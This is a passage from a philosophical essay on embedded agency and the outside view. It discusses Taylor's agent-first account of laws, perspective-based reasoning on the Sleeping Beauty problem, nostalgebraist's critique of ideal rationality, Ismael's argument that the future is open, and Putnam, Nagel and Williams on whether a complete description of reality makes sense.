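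Claims about the agent's own actions are different. An agent can refute "I will take the left path" by going right. It can also refute "I will take action $f()$", where $f$ is any procedure it can finish computing before it acts, by running $f$ and then doing something else, as a counterpredictive device would. Such claims are not laws in Taylor's sense, because a law has to hold whatever the agent does.

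### Running on a computer

Taylor argues that an agent can't rule out that a computer is running it just because a computer's output is also the result of a procedure. Let $C$ be a computer that takes input from a camera, sends output to a motor, and records its whole history. She considers the hypothesis "I effectively run on $C$", which is false if the agent could adopt some policy under which, at some time, it would observe or do one thing while $C$'s record showed another. The agent can test this by following a policy for a while and then reading the record. If it remembers turning left but the record shows that the motor turned right, it does not run on $C$.

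Taylor includes the word "effectively" because running on a computer may involve more than these conditions. The hypothesis doesn't require $C$ to be unique, so an agent can believe it runs on several computers at once. This suits an agent with exact copies, such as the one in Newcomb's problem.

To refute the hypothesis in the way that works against $f()$, the agent would have to learn what $C$ will do at noon and then do something else. But if the agent runs on $C$, its simulation of $C$ is part of what $C$ is doing. A complete simulation would have to include itself, and the agent would not finish simulating every step up to noon until after noon, when it would be too late to do something else.

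A faster machine could run a copy of $C$ and show the agent the result at 11:59. $C$'s behaviour would then depend on what the faster machine displayed, so the display would have to be fixed before the machine could compute what $C$ would do. If the agent is contrary, every display is wrong, as with Ismael's box. But $C$'s motor still turns the same way as the agent, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis that the agent runs on $C$.

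Taylor's argument is about step-by-step simulation, but an agent can sometimes predict its action by a shortcut. If $C$'s program is to wait until noon and then turn left, $C$ can work out at nine o'clock what it will do. This causes no contradiction, because an agent that would defy that conclusion has a different program, and the conclusion would be false of that program. But an agent that wouldn't defy it may know its choice long before it acts, and this kind of agent gets into trouble with the two bills.

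Taylor's account correctly implies that that agent is mistaken. The spurious sentence "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is false as a claim about consequences in Taylor's sense, because the agent could refute it by taking the ten. But the agent also needs a way to recognise this before it chooses, and the account doesn't provide one.

### Determinism and relativism

One reader objected that Taylor's account doesn't threaten ordinary determinism. Determinists hold that something fixes each action in advance, but they don't claim that the agent knows what it is or could compute it in time. Perhaps only the universe can do the calculation, by running. Taylor accepted the point and reworded her text to reject only the cruder claim that some known, computable function determines what an agent does.

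*Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics* contains a longer objection. The critic agrees that falsification is a reasonable place to start but denies that it requires agency. Suppose a box contains either an apple or a pear, and an oracle reports that we would see an apple if we looked. We can then reject the pear hypothesis without looking, because looking only reveals what is already there. Choosing a path is different. Going right would have refuted "I will go left", but if the agent goes left, that fact is no evidence against the sentence.

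This criticism seems right, and it means that Taylor's refutation establishes only that "I will go left" is not a law that would hold whatever the agent did. The statement may still be true, and an outside observer may be able to predict it.

The critic would start from counterfactuals. People in a deterministic universe can drop two different weights, see them land together, and conclude that heavier objects don't fall faster. To call a theory falsifiable before anyone tests it, the critic argues, we need statements like "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false", but we don't need to add "and I could have run it". Taylor replies that saying what an experiment would show seems much the same as saying someone could run it. Rival theories differ only if some possible situation would distinguish them, and an investigator has to choose which situation to examine.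 If one theory implies that all swans are white and another that there are black swans on a certain lake, she should go to that lake. The critic answers that a determinist can make sense of a hypothetical experiment while holding that nobody could have run it.

Taylor and her critic both start with statements about what would happen if the agent acted differently, rather than deriving them from physics. They therefore avoid the problem of how an agent could get such statements from a complete description of the world, which is what Demski and Garrabrant wanted to know.

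Another commenter doubted that a theory can be both critical and relative to agents. Criticism works mainly by exposing contradictions, but a relativist can escape any contradiction by holding that a claim is true for one observer and false for another. Taylor answered that relative claims can contradict each other too. "The train is moving relative to the platform" and "The train is not moving relative to the platform" cannot both be true. Special relativity is falsifiable even though it treats positions and velocities as relative.

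The commenter was not satisfied, because a determined relativist can always make the claims relative to something further. The commenter also made the good point that a test isn't subjective just because an agent has to carry it out. Any number of people can read the same printout. Taylor allows that a community's shared observations can refute a theory, but she thinks Robinson Crusoe could do science alone.

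Taylor's account uses no outside hypotheses, and she also rejects the idea of a reality independent of any viewpoint. She contrasts her account with Gary Drescher's view that the universe is a fixed block of space and time in which agents make choices even though everything they do is already settled. She doesn't expect to disagree with him about the result of any experiment, so their dispute is about metaphysics. She also concedes that her account is nearly solipsistic so far, because it has only one agent and she hasn't yet explained what it would mean for others to exist.

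### The first person as an axiom

Although Taylor starts from the agent, she lets it form hypotheses about which computer it runs on. A forum writer who uses the name dadadarren thinks that some questions of this kind have no answer. They are common in anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists, or that one exists at a particular place or time. dadadarren's *Anthropics and Embedded Agency* (2021) proposes to settle its puzzles by perspective-based reasoning, which has three rules:

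- Reasoning from a particular perspective is more basic than reasoning from none.
- A perspective is primitive, like an axiom. Nothing explains why I am this person or why it is now, so "I am this particular person" and "today is Monday" have no probability.
- An argument that starts from one perspective has to stay in it.

To illustrate the third rule, imagine that Alex wakes up in a maze with a map beside him. From outside, the layout of the maze is known and Alex's location is not. From his own perspective, Alex knows where he is, namely here, but not where the rest of the maze lies. Each description makes sense on its own, but if we combined the known parts of both, we would conclude that Alex knows both the maze and his location, and so isn't lost.

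### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known puzzle in anthropics is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he wakes her on Monday only. If it lands tails, he wakes her on Monday, erases her memory of it, and wakes her again on Tuesday. How probable should she consider heads when she wakes, and what should she think if she then learns that it is Monday? There are three main answers:

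| Position | Heads, on waking | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis's halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A thirder treats the three possible awakenings, one with heads and two with tails, as equally likely. David Lewis kept the probability of heads at 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each awakening with tails. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out one of the tails awakenings, and the probability of heads rises to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. This is strange because the experimenter could wait until Monday evening to toss the coin, and Beauty would then give a fair coin that hasn't been tossed a 2/3 chance of landing heads. A double halfer keeps the probability at 1/2 throughout but has to explain why learning that it is Monday makes no difference.

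According to *Perspective Reasoning and the Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, thirders and Lewis both combine first-person and third-person reasoning. "Today" picks out a day only from Beauty's own perspective, since an outsider may see two days on which she is awake. But thirders and Lewis give "today is Monday" a probability by treating today as one item on a list of days, as an outsider would. If Beauty keeps to her own perspective, she learns nothing by waking up, because she was bound to find herself awake, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. "Today is Tuesday" never had a probability, so ruling it out leaves nothing to redistribute, and the probability of heads is still 1/2.

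Other double halfers reach the same answer with the Halfer Rule, which lets Beauty revise her beliefs about the world using only the part of her evidence that doesn't depend on who she is or what time it is. Conitzer (2015) objects with a simple case in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*. Suppose Beauty wakes on both days, with her memory erased in between, and each day she sees the result of a separate coin toss. Today she sees heads. What is the probability that the two coins match?

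Under the Halfer Rule, she has learned only that at least one coin landed heads. This rules out two tails and leaves three equally likely cases. The coins match in just one of them, so the probability of a match is 1/3. If she sees tails, the same reasoning gives 1/3. On Sunday she therefore assigns probability 1/2 to a match but already knows that she will lower it to 1/3 whatever she sees. Perspective-based reasoning keeps the probability at 1/2, because today's coin carries no information about the other day's coin.

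The ban on mixing perspectives has a drawback, which appears when two people share what they know. Suppose an alien visits a sleeping man and tosses a fair coin. On heads, it leaves him intact. On tails, it cuts him down the middle and adds a perfect copy of the missing half to each side, so that two people wake up with his memories. Call the one with the original left half L and the other R. The alien puts each person who wakes up in a separate room, so one of the two rooms is empty if the coin landed heads. A friend enters one of the rooms at random and finds someone there.

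Over a thousand repetitions, the friend finds someone about 750 times, and the coin landed heads in about 250 of those cases. So the friend should give heads a probability of 1/3. But the man in the room had an even chance of meeting the friend whichever way the coin landed, so the meeting gives him no reason to move from 1/2. dadadarren accepts that the two can share everything they know and still disagree. From his own perspective, the man knows that the friend met *him*, but the friend can know only that he met one of the people who woke up, and no description would convey the difference.

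### Betting on which copy one is

dadadarren (2022), in *The First-Person Perspective Is Not A Random Sample*, defends the claim that "I am L" has no probability. There is some support for it in a puzzle about copying. Suppose that a machine turns one person into ten. If it makes every copy directly from the original, each of the ten seems to have a 10% chance of being "me". If it makes each new copy from the previous one, the chances seem to be 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. The same ten people leave the machine either way, so it is unclear what these numbers could be measuring.

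The main objection comes from a commenter, benjamincosman, who asks how dadadarren would bet in two games. In the first, the alien has split you once, and you win $1,000 for correctly saying "I am L" or $999 for correctly saying "I am not L". In the second, it has split you twice, into LL, LR, RL and RR, and you win $1,000 for correctly saying "I am LR" or $999 for correctly saying "I am not LR". benjamincosman would say "I am L" in the first game and "I am not LR" in the second, because 0.25 × $1,000 = $250 is much less than 0.75 × $999 = $749.25. He calls 0.25 and 0.75 probabilities, but would be happy to call them something else.

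dadadarren replies that no answer is better than any other for a player who wants to maximise his own winnings. If all four copies say "I am not LR", they win $2,997 between them, compared with $1,000 if they all say "I am LR". That is a good reason for a group to adopt the policy, but it doesn't show that the policy is best for *me*. dadadarren would simply give the positive answer in both games to save effort.

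benjamincosman then adds a coin. In front of each copy in the first game is a machine with two buttons. One machine pays $1,000 for pressing "I am L", and the other pays $999 for pressing "I am not L". Before anyone presses anything, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the machines. It lands tails, so he leaves them where they are. dadadarren now agrees that "I am L" is the right button, because a fair coin has settled which machine is where. A toss that moved nothing has turned a question with no answer into an easy one.

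dadadarren's defence appeals to repetition. If I keep tossing a coin, the share of heads that I see will approach one half. If the alien keeps splitting me, there is no reason for the share of times that I turn out to be L to approach any particular value, unless we assume that I am a random choice among the copies. Someone could be L every time, and dadadarren won't even call that unlikely. It would just be who that person is.

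The reply is consistent, but it depends on a distinction that is hard to apply. According to dadadarren, if a machine creates one person in each of a hundred rooms, "I am in room 53" has no probability. If it creates a hundred people and then assigns them to rooms at random, the probability is 1%. benjamincosman describes a series of machines that lead from one case to the other in small steps. One of them writes out a hundred complete specifications for people, shuffles the list, and then creates each person directly in a room. dadadarren's verdict on this machine depends on whether a person's identity is already part of the specification, and dadadarren doesn't think that question has a solid answer.

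JBlack, commenting on dadadarren's *Don't Use the "God's-Eye View" in Anthropic Problems* (2021), raises a broader worry that if everything about oneself, including what one has observed, is a bare fact with no explanation, then nothing needs an explanation. The objection applies only if the axiom covers what one has observed. dadadarren could answer that it covers only which person I am, and that what that person sees can still be explained in the usual way.

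The more serious difficulty for embedded agents is that perspective-based reasoning closely resembles Demski and Garrabrant's dualistic agent. It takes the division between self and world as given, leaves the self unanalysed, and forbids switching to another division partway through the reasoning. *Anthropics and Embedded Agency* presents this resemblance as an attraction, and dadadarren concludes that theorists should not dismiss the dualistic model so easily.

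But an embedded agent often has to know where it is in the world. Suppose a technician starts a copy of the same program on each of a hundred computers, one of which has a failing battery. Each copy has to decide whether to stop and save its work. If the technician shuffled the computers first, a copy can assign a 1% probability to being on the faulty one. If she didn't, on dadadarren's view this probability doesn't exist, and the copy has no way to weigh the risk to itself.

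## Do the difficulties require giving up the outside view?

A program that may be running on the computer with the failing battery can estimate its risk only by considering all hundred computers, as the technician does. So an outside view is of some use to embedded agents. But critics have argued that this view gives them no guidance and misrepresents what they can know, and that the idea of a complete outside description makes no sense.

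### Theories for an evaluator outside the universe

Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of rational belief that does for embedded agents what Bayesian theory does for dualistic ones. A long comment under MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* argues that this is not a reasonable thing to want. It comes from a writer with the pen name nostalgebraist, who also published it as *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*

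Let $S$ be the set of strategies that agents could actually carry out. To describe the best possible behaviour, a theorist defines a rule $R$ that finds the best strategy in $S$, given the agent's observations, and follows it. More often, $R$ averages over the strategies and gives more weight to those that have done well. $R$ can do about as well as any strategy in $S$, but it usually isn't in $S$ itself, because no practical agent can search through all of $S$. In Solomonoff's theory, $S$ contains computable predictors and $R$ is uncomputable. In logical induction, $S$ contains the strategies that fast programs can carry out, and $R$ is slower than any of those programs. Ordinary Bayesian theory fits the pattern less neatly, as nostalgebraist admits.

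Any agent someone builds follows a single strategy in $S$. Suppose a weather station can use three forecasting rules: repeat yesterday's weather, give the monthly average, or go by the barometer. An engineer finds that an average of the three, weighted by past success, does better than any of them alone. The station can compute this average too, so it was already in $S$. $S$ likewise contains every other good strategy that a computer can carry out, so $R$ adds only what no agent can use.

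For the same reason, nostalgebraist denies that good agents approximate $R$. A strong chess player often makes the move that would win a vote among all possible players, with votes weighted by past results, but she doesn't choose it by holding even a rough version of that vote.

One commenter compared this to saying that we need airplanes but not fluid dynamics. A general theory can also lead to a practical method. An engineer tracking a moving depth camera can start from an exact formulation that is too hard to solve, then add simplifying assumptions until she has a working method that needs little computation. If the method later fails, she can check the assumptions one by one. In reply, nostalgebraist accepts that general theories can be valuable and objects only to using this type of theory to explain why some practical agents do well and others badly.

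Another commenter brought up chess programs. Perfect play would require a search through every possible continuation, which no computer can finish, but programs that search a few moves ahead and then estimate who is winning play quite well. The answer from nostalgebraist is that there are many ways to cut an ideal short, and some are much better than others. Series for π illustrate this. Here are the first five terms of two of them:

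$$4 - \tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{4}{5} - \tfrac{4}{7} + \tfrac{4}{9} \approx 3.340$$

$$3 + \tfrac{4}{2\cdot3\cdot4} - \tfrac{4}{4\cdot5\cdot6} + \tfrac{4}{6\cdot7\cdot8} - \tfrac{4}{8\cdot9\cdot10} \approx 3.140$$

Both series add up to π if we continue them forever, so their having the same limit can't explain why the second is already close and the first isn't. Similarly, a short search works in chess because of facts about chess and about how the program estimates positions.

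A reader of nostalgebraist's post pointed to programs that search for good neural network designs. These programs sample from a huge range of strategies and test only a few, so a practical system can work both on a problem and on how it solves problems. This doesn't refute the argument, because any search a computer can run is itself a strategy in $S$.

But the argument then proves less than it seems to. Suppose the weather station predicts with a weighted average of a thousand rules, starting with equal weights and adjusting them by the rules' track records. On the logarithmic scale, its total prediction error exceeds that of the best rule by at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. Solomonoff's predictor has the same kind of guarantee for a larger set of rules. The weighted average is in $S$, as nostalgebraist says, but a designer has to choose among the strategies in $S$, and the theorem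 gives her a reason to choose this one. Negative results also help her, because she won't try to write a program with fully coherent beliefs about arithmetic if she knows that none exists.

The objection therefore applies to the modeller's outside view only when it is used to set ideals for agents to approximate. It doesn't affect whether a theorist can describe agents from outside. Comparing $R$ with everything in $S$ is itself such a description.

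### The future as an object of knowledge

Someone who looks across a landscape thinks of it as already there and coming into view. Most people don't think of the future in this way. They think of it as coming into existence as they experience it. Relativity seems to contradict them, because it treats past and future events alike as parts of one four-dimensional whole. But Ismael, in *The Open Universe*, argues that for an agent inside the world, the ordinary view of the future is correct. Her argument has three premises:

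- An agent's representations are physical events in the world it represents. Its forecasts affect what it does, and what it does affects other things.
- Some facts about the world therefore depend on how the agent represents them. Ismael calls this interference.
- Interference affects the future but not the past. The universe was once in a state of very low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered state), and its entropy has risen since. Because of this thermodynamic gradient, the present contains detailed records of the past, such as footprints, but not of the future. An agent's actions will leave records of their own, but they make no difference to events that have already left theirs.

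She concludes that the agent can't treat its future as something simply there to be known, because it can use any forecast as a reason to do something else.

Eight commentaries appeared with the article. In *Author Response to Commentaries* (2024, online August 2025), Ismael distinguishes interference from ignorance and disturbance. If a wall hides a garden, the onlooker is ignorant of what is behind it. If she opens the fridge to check whether the light is on, she disturbs what she wants to observe. In both cases, there was a fact that didn't depend on her attempt to discover it. In cases of interference, there is no such independent fact. A detective can suspect the husband one day and the butler the next without affecting who committed the crime, but when a patient changes her mind all night about a risky operation, whether she has it depends on what she decides.

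The physicist Carlo Rovelli, in his *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"*, finds this convincing but thinks it doesn't need the paradoxical questions Ismael starts with, such as asking a computer whether its next answer will be "no". A deterministic chess program evaluates many continuations before it moves. The future is literally open for the program, because it represents several futures and its calculation helps determine which one happens. Ismael agrees that this connection between knowledge and action is what matters, with or without a paradox.

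She also argues from relativity that an agent's past never fixes its future, because events that have not yet affected the agent can do so later. Rovelli considers this true but beside the point, because in a perfectly sealed box nothing could arrive from outside, and the apparent conflict between determinism and an open future would return.

In *The practical arrow*, Price asks whether self-reference alone could give anyone the sense of controlling the future. He adapts the film *Wings of Desire*, in which angels watch over the people of Berlin. Each of Price's angels sits on one person's shoulder and tries to predict what that person will do. The predictions may unsettle the person in ways the angel can't foresee, and so turn out false. This is interference, but the angel has no wishes about the material world and makes no decisions in it. Price then imagines a mind that stands to its own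 body as an angel stands to its Berliner. This mind would be part of what it predicts, but it would still only be a spectator. Ismael agrees that deliberation takes more than self-reference. An agent must also be organised to use interference for its own ends.

Price's second objection concerns the past. Suppose that people who grew up in Berlin tend to crave a certain doughnut. If a woman chooses that doughnut, an onlooker has some evidence that she grew up there. But it would make no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up there, since a choice made for that reason would break the usual correlation. Price argues that the correlation breaks on the side of the choice where deliberation happens, which for us is the past. To explain why we can't affect the past, we therefore have to mention the direction in which agents deliberate, as well as the records that physics provides.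 Ismael replies that physics explains this direction too, because agents evolved to exploit the thermodynamic gradient.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2024), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, doubt that an in-principle limit on prediction explains why the future seems open. People have never come close to predicting the future in detail, and this practical failure seems enough to explain the feeling. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also describe someone who predicts her own choice. Pippa works in Michigan and is considering a job in Hong Kong. Her friend Janet is sure that she will stay, and during a break Pippa has the same thought. She then goes back to deliberating and decides to stay. She could predict her decision because the part of her mind that made the prediction did not influence the part that was deliberating.

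Ismael accepts that people can often predict their own actions, but replies that they can act on any prediction they know about, including by defying it, so whether the prediction is true depends on what they decide. This is correct, but it means that Pippa can know her own future as long as knowing it doesn't change her mind. An agent can't treat its choice as already settled while it is still using that information to choose.

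In *Stepping down from mere appearance*, Shrapnel, Evans and Milburn (2023) support Ismael with a physical model of a learning machine. Heat flowing from a hot region to a cold one powers the machine. It has actuators that act on the world, sensors that respond to the world, and a part that learns. Whenever the machine acts, the learning part predicts what the sensors will register. Errors waste energy, so the learning part adjusts itself until its predictions are nearly right. This requires matching each sensor reading with the action that led to it, which puts the readings in order. Shrapnel and colleagues regard this order as the machine's own representation of time. Since the machine learns about the world through its actions, it is always at the centre of its own model.

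Shrapnel and colleagues conclude, like Ismael, that nobody can have a pure and complete conception of the world that is independent of agents. But the model doesn't quite show this. They allow that a machine that only watched might conceivably learn something about causes, and claim only that an agent in a complex world would find it exceedingly difficult to leave its own actions out of its model.

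According to Ismael, the commentator Zijian Zhu accuses her of wrongly inferring an unstable world from unstable representations. He asks why he can't have had different opinions at different times about one fixed piece of reality. She answers that nobody can separate representation from reality in this way, because representations are part of reality.

That answer does not seem to meet the objection. A map hanging in the town hall is part of the town, but we can still ask whether it shows the town correctly. Similarly, a complete history of the patient's night would include her changes of mind, her decision and its consequences. The history could be entirely fixed even though her thoughts helped determine it. The external observer who predicts the contrary voter relies on a history of this kind.

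Ismael concedes much of this. She sees a threat of contradiction only in what an agent can truthfully represent, not in physics. In her response, she adds that interference doesn't threaten objectivity or realism, and that cosmologists can still imagine the universe from outside, since human decisions won't affect its large-scale structure. She objects when philosophers treat the outside description as the way things really are and dismiss the openness of the future as an illusion.

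Ismael's argument applies most clearly to outside hypotheses. While an agent deliberates, its description of the world has to leave open what it will do and whatever depends on that. The agent that takes the five-dollar bill goes wrong because it settles these things too early. The argument does not affect the modeller's outside view. Ismael recommends a version of that view, the "side-on view", in which the modeller treats an agent as a physical system and examines how the agent's representations affect the world around it.

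### Does a complete description make sense?

Another commentator, Christoph Hoerl, asks whether Ismael's view leaves room for what Bernard Williams called an absolute conception of reality, one that resolves the differences between particular points of view. Ismael thinks in one sense it does. For example, a woman may look forward to a concert for months, feel tense during it, and remember it with relief. She can easily understand these as three attitudes to one event. But if an absolute conception has to be a complete and accurate list of the facts, Ismael thinks nobody inside the world can have one.

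Something can be unavailable to everyone and still make sense. Nobody will ever know how many leaves fell in Europe in the year 1000, but few people would deny that some number did. Putnam makes a stronger objection to the God's-eye view, arguing that the idea of a single true and complete description is incoherent.

One of Putnam's arguments in *Reason, Truth and History* concerns reference, the relation between words and things. Suppose a world contains only a sleeping cat called Tib and a dog that is awake. The sentence "Tib is asleep" is true. If we reinterpret the language so that "Tib" names the dog and "asleep" applies to whatever is awake, the sentence is still true, but it is now about the dog. If we reinterpret all the words of a language in a coordinated way, every sentence can keep its truth value. The list of true sentences therefore doesn't determine what the words refer to.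 A metaphysical realist needs one correct relation between words and things, and Putnam thinks that only an observer with a God's-eye view of both could single it out.

Realists often answer that causes determine reference. The word "cat" refers to cats because cats, not dogs, lead people to use it. Putnam replies that "cause" is also a word, so we can reinterpret it along with the others. The realist can answer that causation itself determines reference, whatever the word "cause" means. That solves the problem if there are facts about causation that don't depend on any theory, but Putnam denies that there are.

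Putnam also argues from how we count objects. A world with three particles contains three objects if only particles count as objects, but seven if every combination of particles counts as well (three single particles, three pairs and one triple). Putnam holds that there is no answer to how many objects there really are until we decide what counts as an object. This is less damaging to realism than it seems, since one description can state both results, each with its own way of counting.

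Nagel rejects any attempt to limit reality to what we can conceive. In *The View from Nowhere*, he imagines people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They couldn't understand the equations of electromagnetism, but the equations would still be true of their world. Some truths may be beyond us in the same way. Nagel can therefore believe in a reality that extends past all our descriptions without believing that one description could capture it.

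Williams started from the idea that knowledge is about something that is there anyway. Suppose one person sees a tower from far away and thinks it is round, while another stands beside it and sees that it is square. If both are looking at the same tower, there should be a wider account that includes the tower and both observers, and explains why it looks different to each. We can keep widening the account to explain how other observers differ, and the absolute conception is what this process aims at. Williams saw that this conception is empty if we say only that it describes whatever all these views are views of, but that if we fill in the details, we seem to have just one more view, expressed in our own concepts. He proposed using concepts that depend as little as possible on human senses, like those of physics, so that investigators with very different senses could come to agree. Putnam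 objected that the account would also have to explain how thoughts can be about things, and that physics doesn't explain this.

Neither defence requires anyone to stand outside the world. To get from "nobody could have a complete description" to "the idea makes no sense", an opponent needs another premise, for example that a claim has meaning only if some agent could test it. Taylor's agent-first theory contains such a premise, which Nagel would deny. The theorems about observers inside the world don't help the opponent. Breuer's theorem describes states that an observer can't tell apart, which makes sense only if the states differ. Grim's argument leads to a contradiction only if one collects all truths into a single set.

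Putnam argues against viewpoint-free reality. A theorist can still compare the beliefs of the imaginary agent Cai with the grid it lives on, since she has specified both. She can't make the same comparison for her own language, just as Tarski's metalanguage can define truth for another language but not for itself.

### Can anyone deny the outside view from inside?

"There is no outside view" seems to be a claim about every possible view of the world. To know it is true, a critic would apparently have to survey all of them, which would require an outside view. If she says instead that it is true only from her own point of view, people with other points of view can ignore it. Plantinga made the same kind of objection to Grim.

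The theorems about embedded agents make the critic's position harder to defend because they rely on an outside view. Wolpert's proofs start with the set of all possible histories of the universe. Shrapnel and colleagues describe their learning machine, its surroundings and the flow of energy between them from a perspective the machine doesn't have. If such descriptions made no sense, the results that depend on them wouldn't either, and the critic couldn't use those results as evidence.

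A critic of the outside view can reply that she assumes it only to refute it. This is a legitimate method of argument, but the assumption must lead to a contradiction, and most of the theorems prove only that there are limits. A complete history of the universe can exist even if no observer in it can know the whole of it.

The theorist's better reply is that she can establish a limit that also applies to her. Peano arithmetic, for example, can prove Gödel's second theorem about itself, which is that if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Wolpert's theorem likewise applies to Wolpert, since he is part of the universe. Rovelli makes the related point that an outsider's account of someone deliberating is still the knowledge of another physical being, and is incomplete because it leaves that being out. On this answer, a theorist can only be outside part of the world.

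The critic can still talk about the world as a whole. Ismael explains in a footnote that her view from outside consists only of what stays the same when we move from one inside perspective to another. Relativity provides an example. Suppose one observer finds that two flashes of light are 5 years and 3 light-years apart. A second observer, who travels from the first flash to the second, finds that they are 4 years apart and happen in the same place. The observers disagree about both time and distance, but if each subtracts the square of the distance from the square of the time, both get 16 (25 − 9 for the first and 16 − 0 for the second). Both can calculate this number from inside the universe.

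A defender of the outside view can accept all of this and answer that the view is a way of describing things, not a place. A theorist who proves something about all observers, including herself, is using it. The defender can add that a theorist often has to trust something that the system she describes can't establish. For example, Peano arithmetic proves only that if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Anyone who concludes that it can't prove its own consistency is also relying on its being consistent, which it can't prove.

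The two sides then have little left to dispute about the modeller's outside view, but they still disagree about viewpoint-free reality. Suppose a hundred photographers in a hall each take one picture without using mirrors, and every camera appears in someone else's picture. No picture shows the camera that took it. The defender says the hall and its hundred cameras were there all along, and each picture shows part of the scene. The critic answers that this description of the hall is one more picture, which must also have been taken from some viewpoint.
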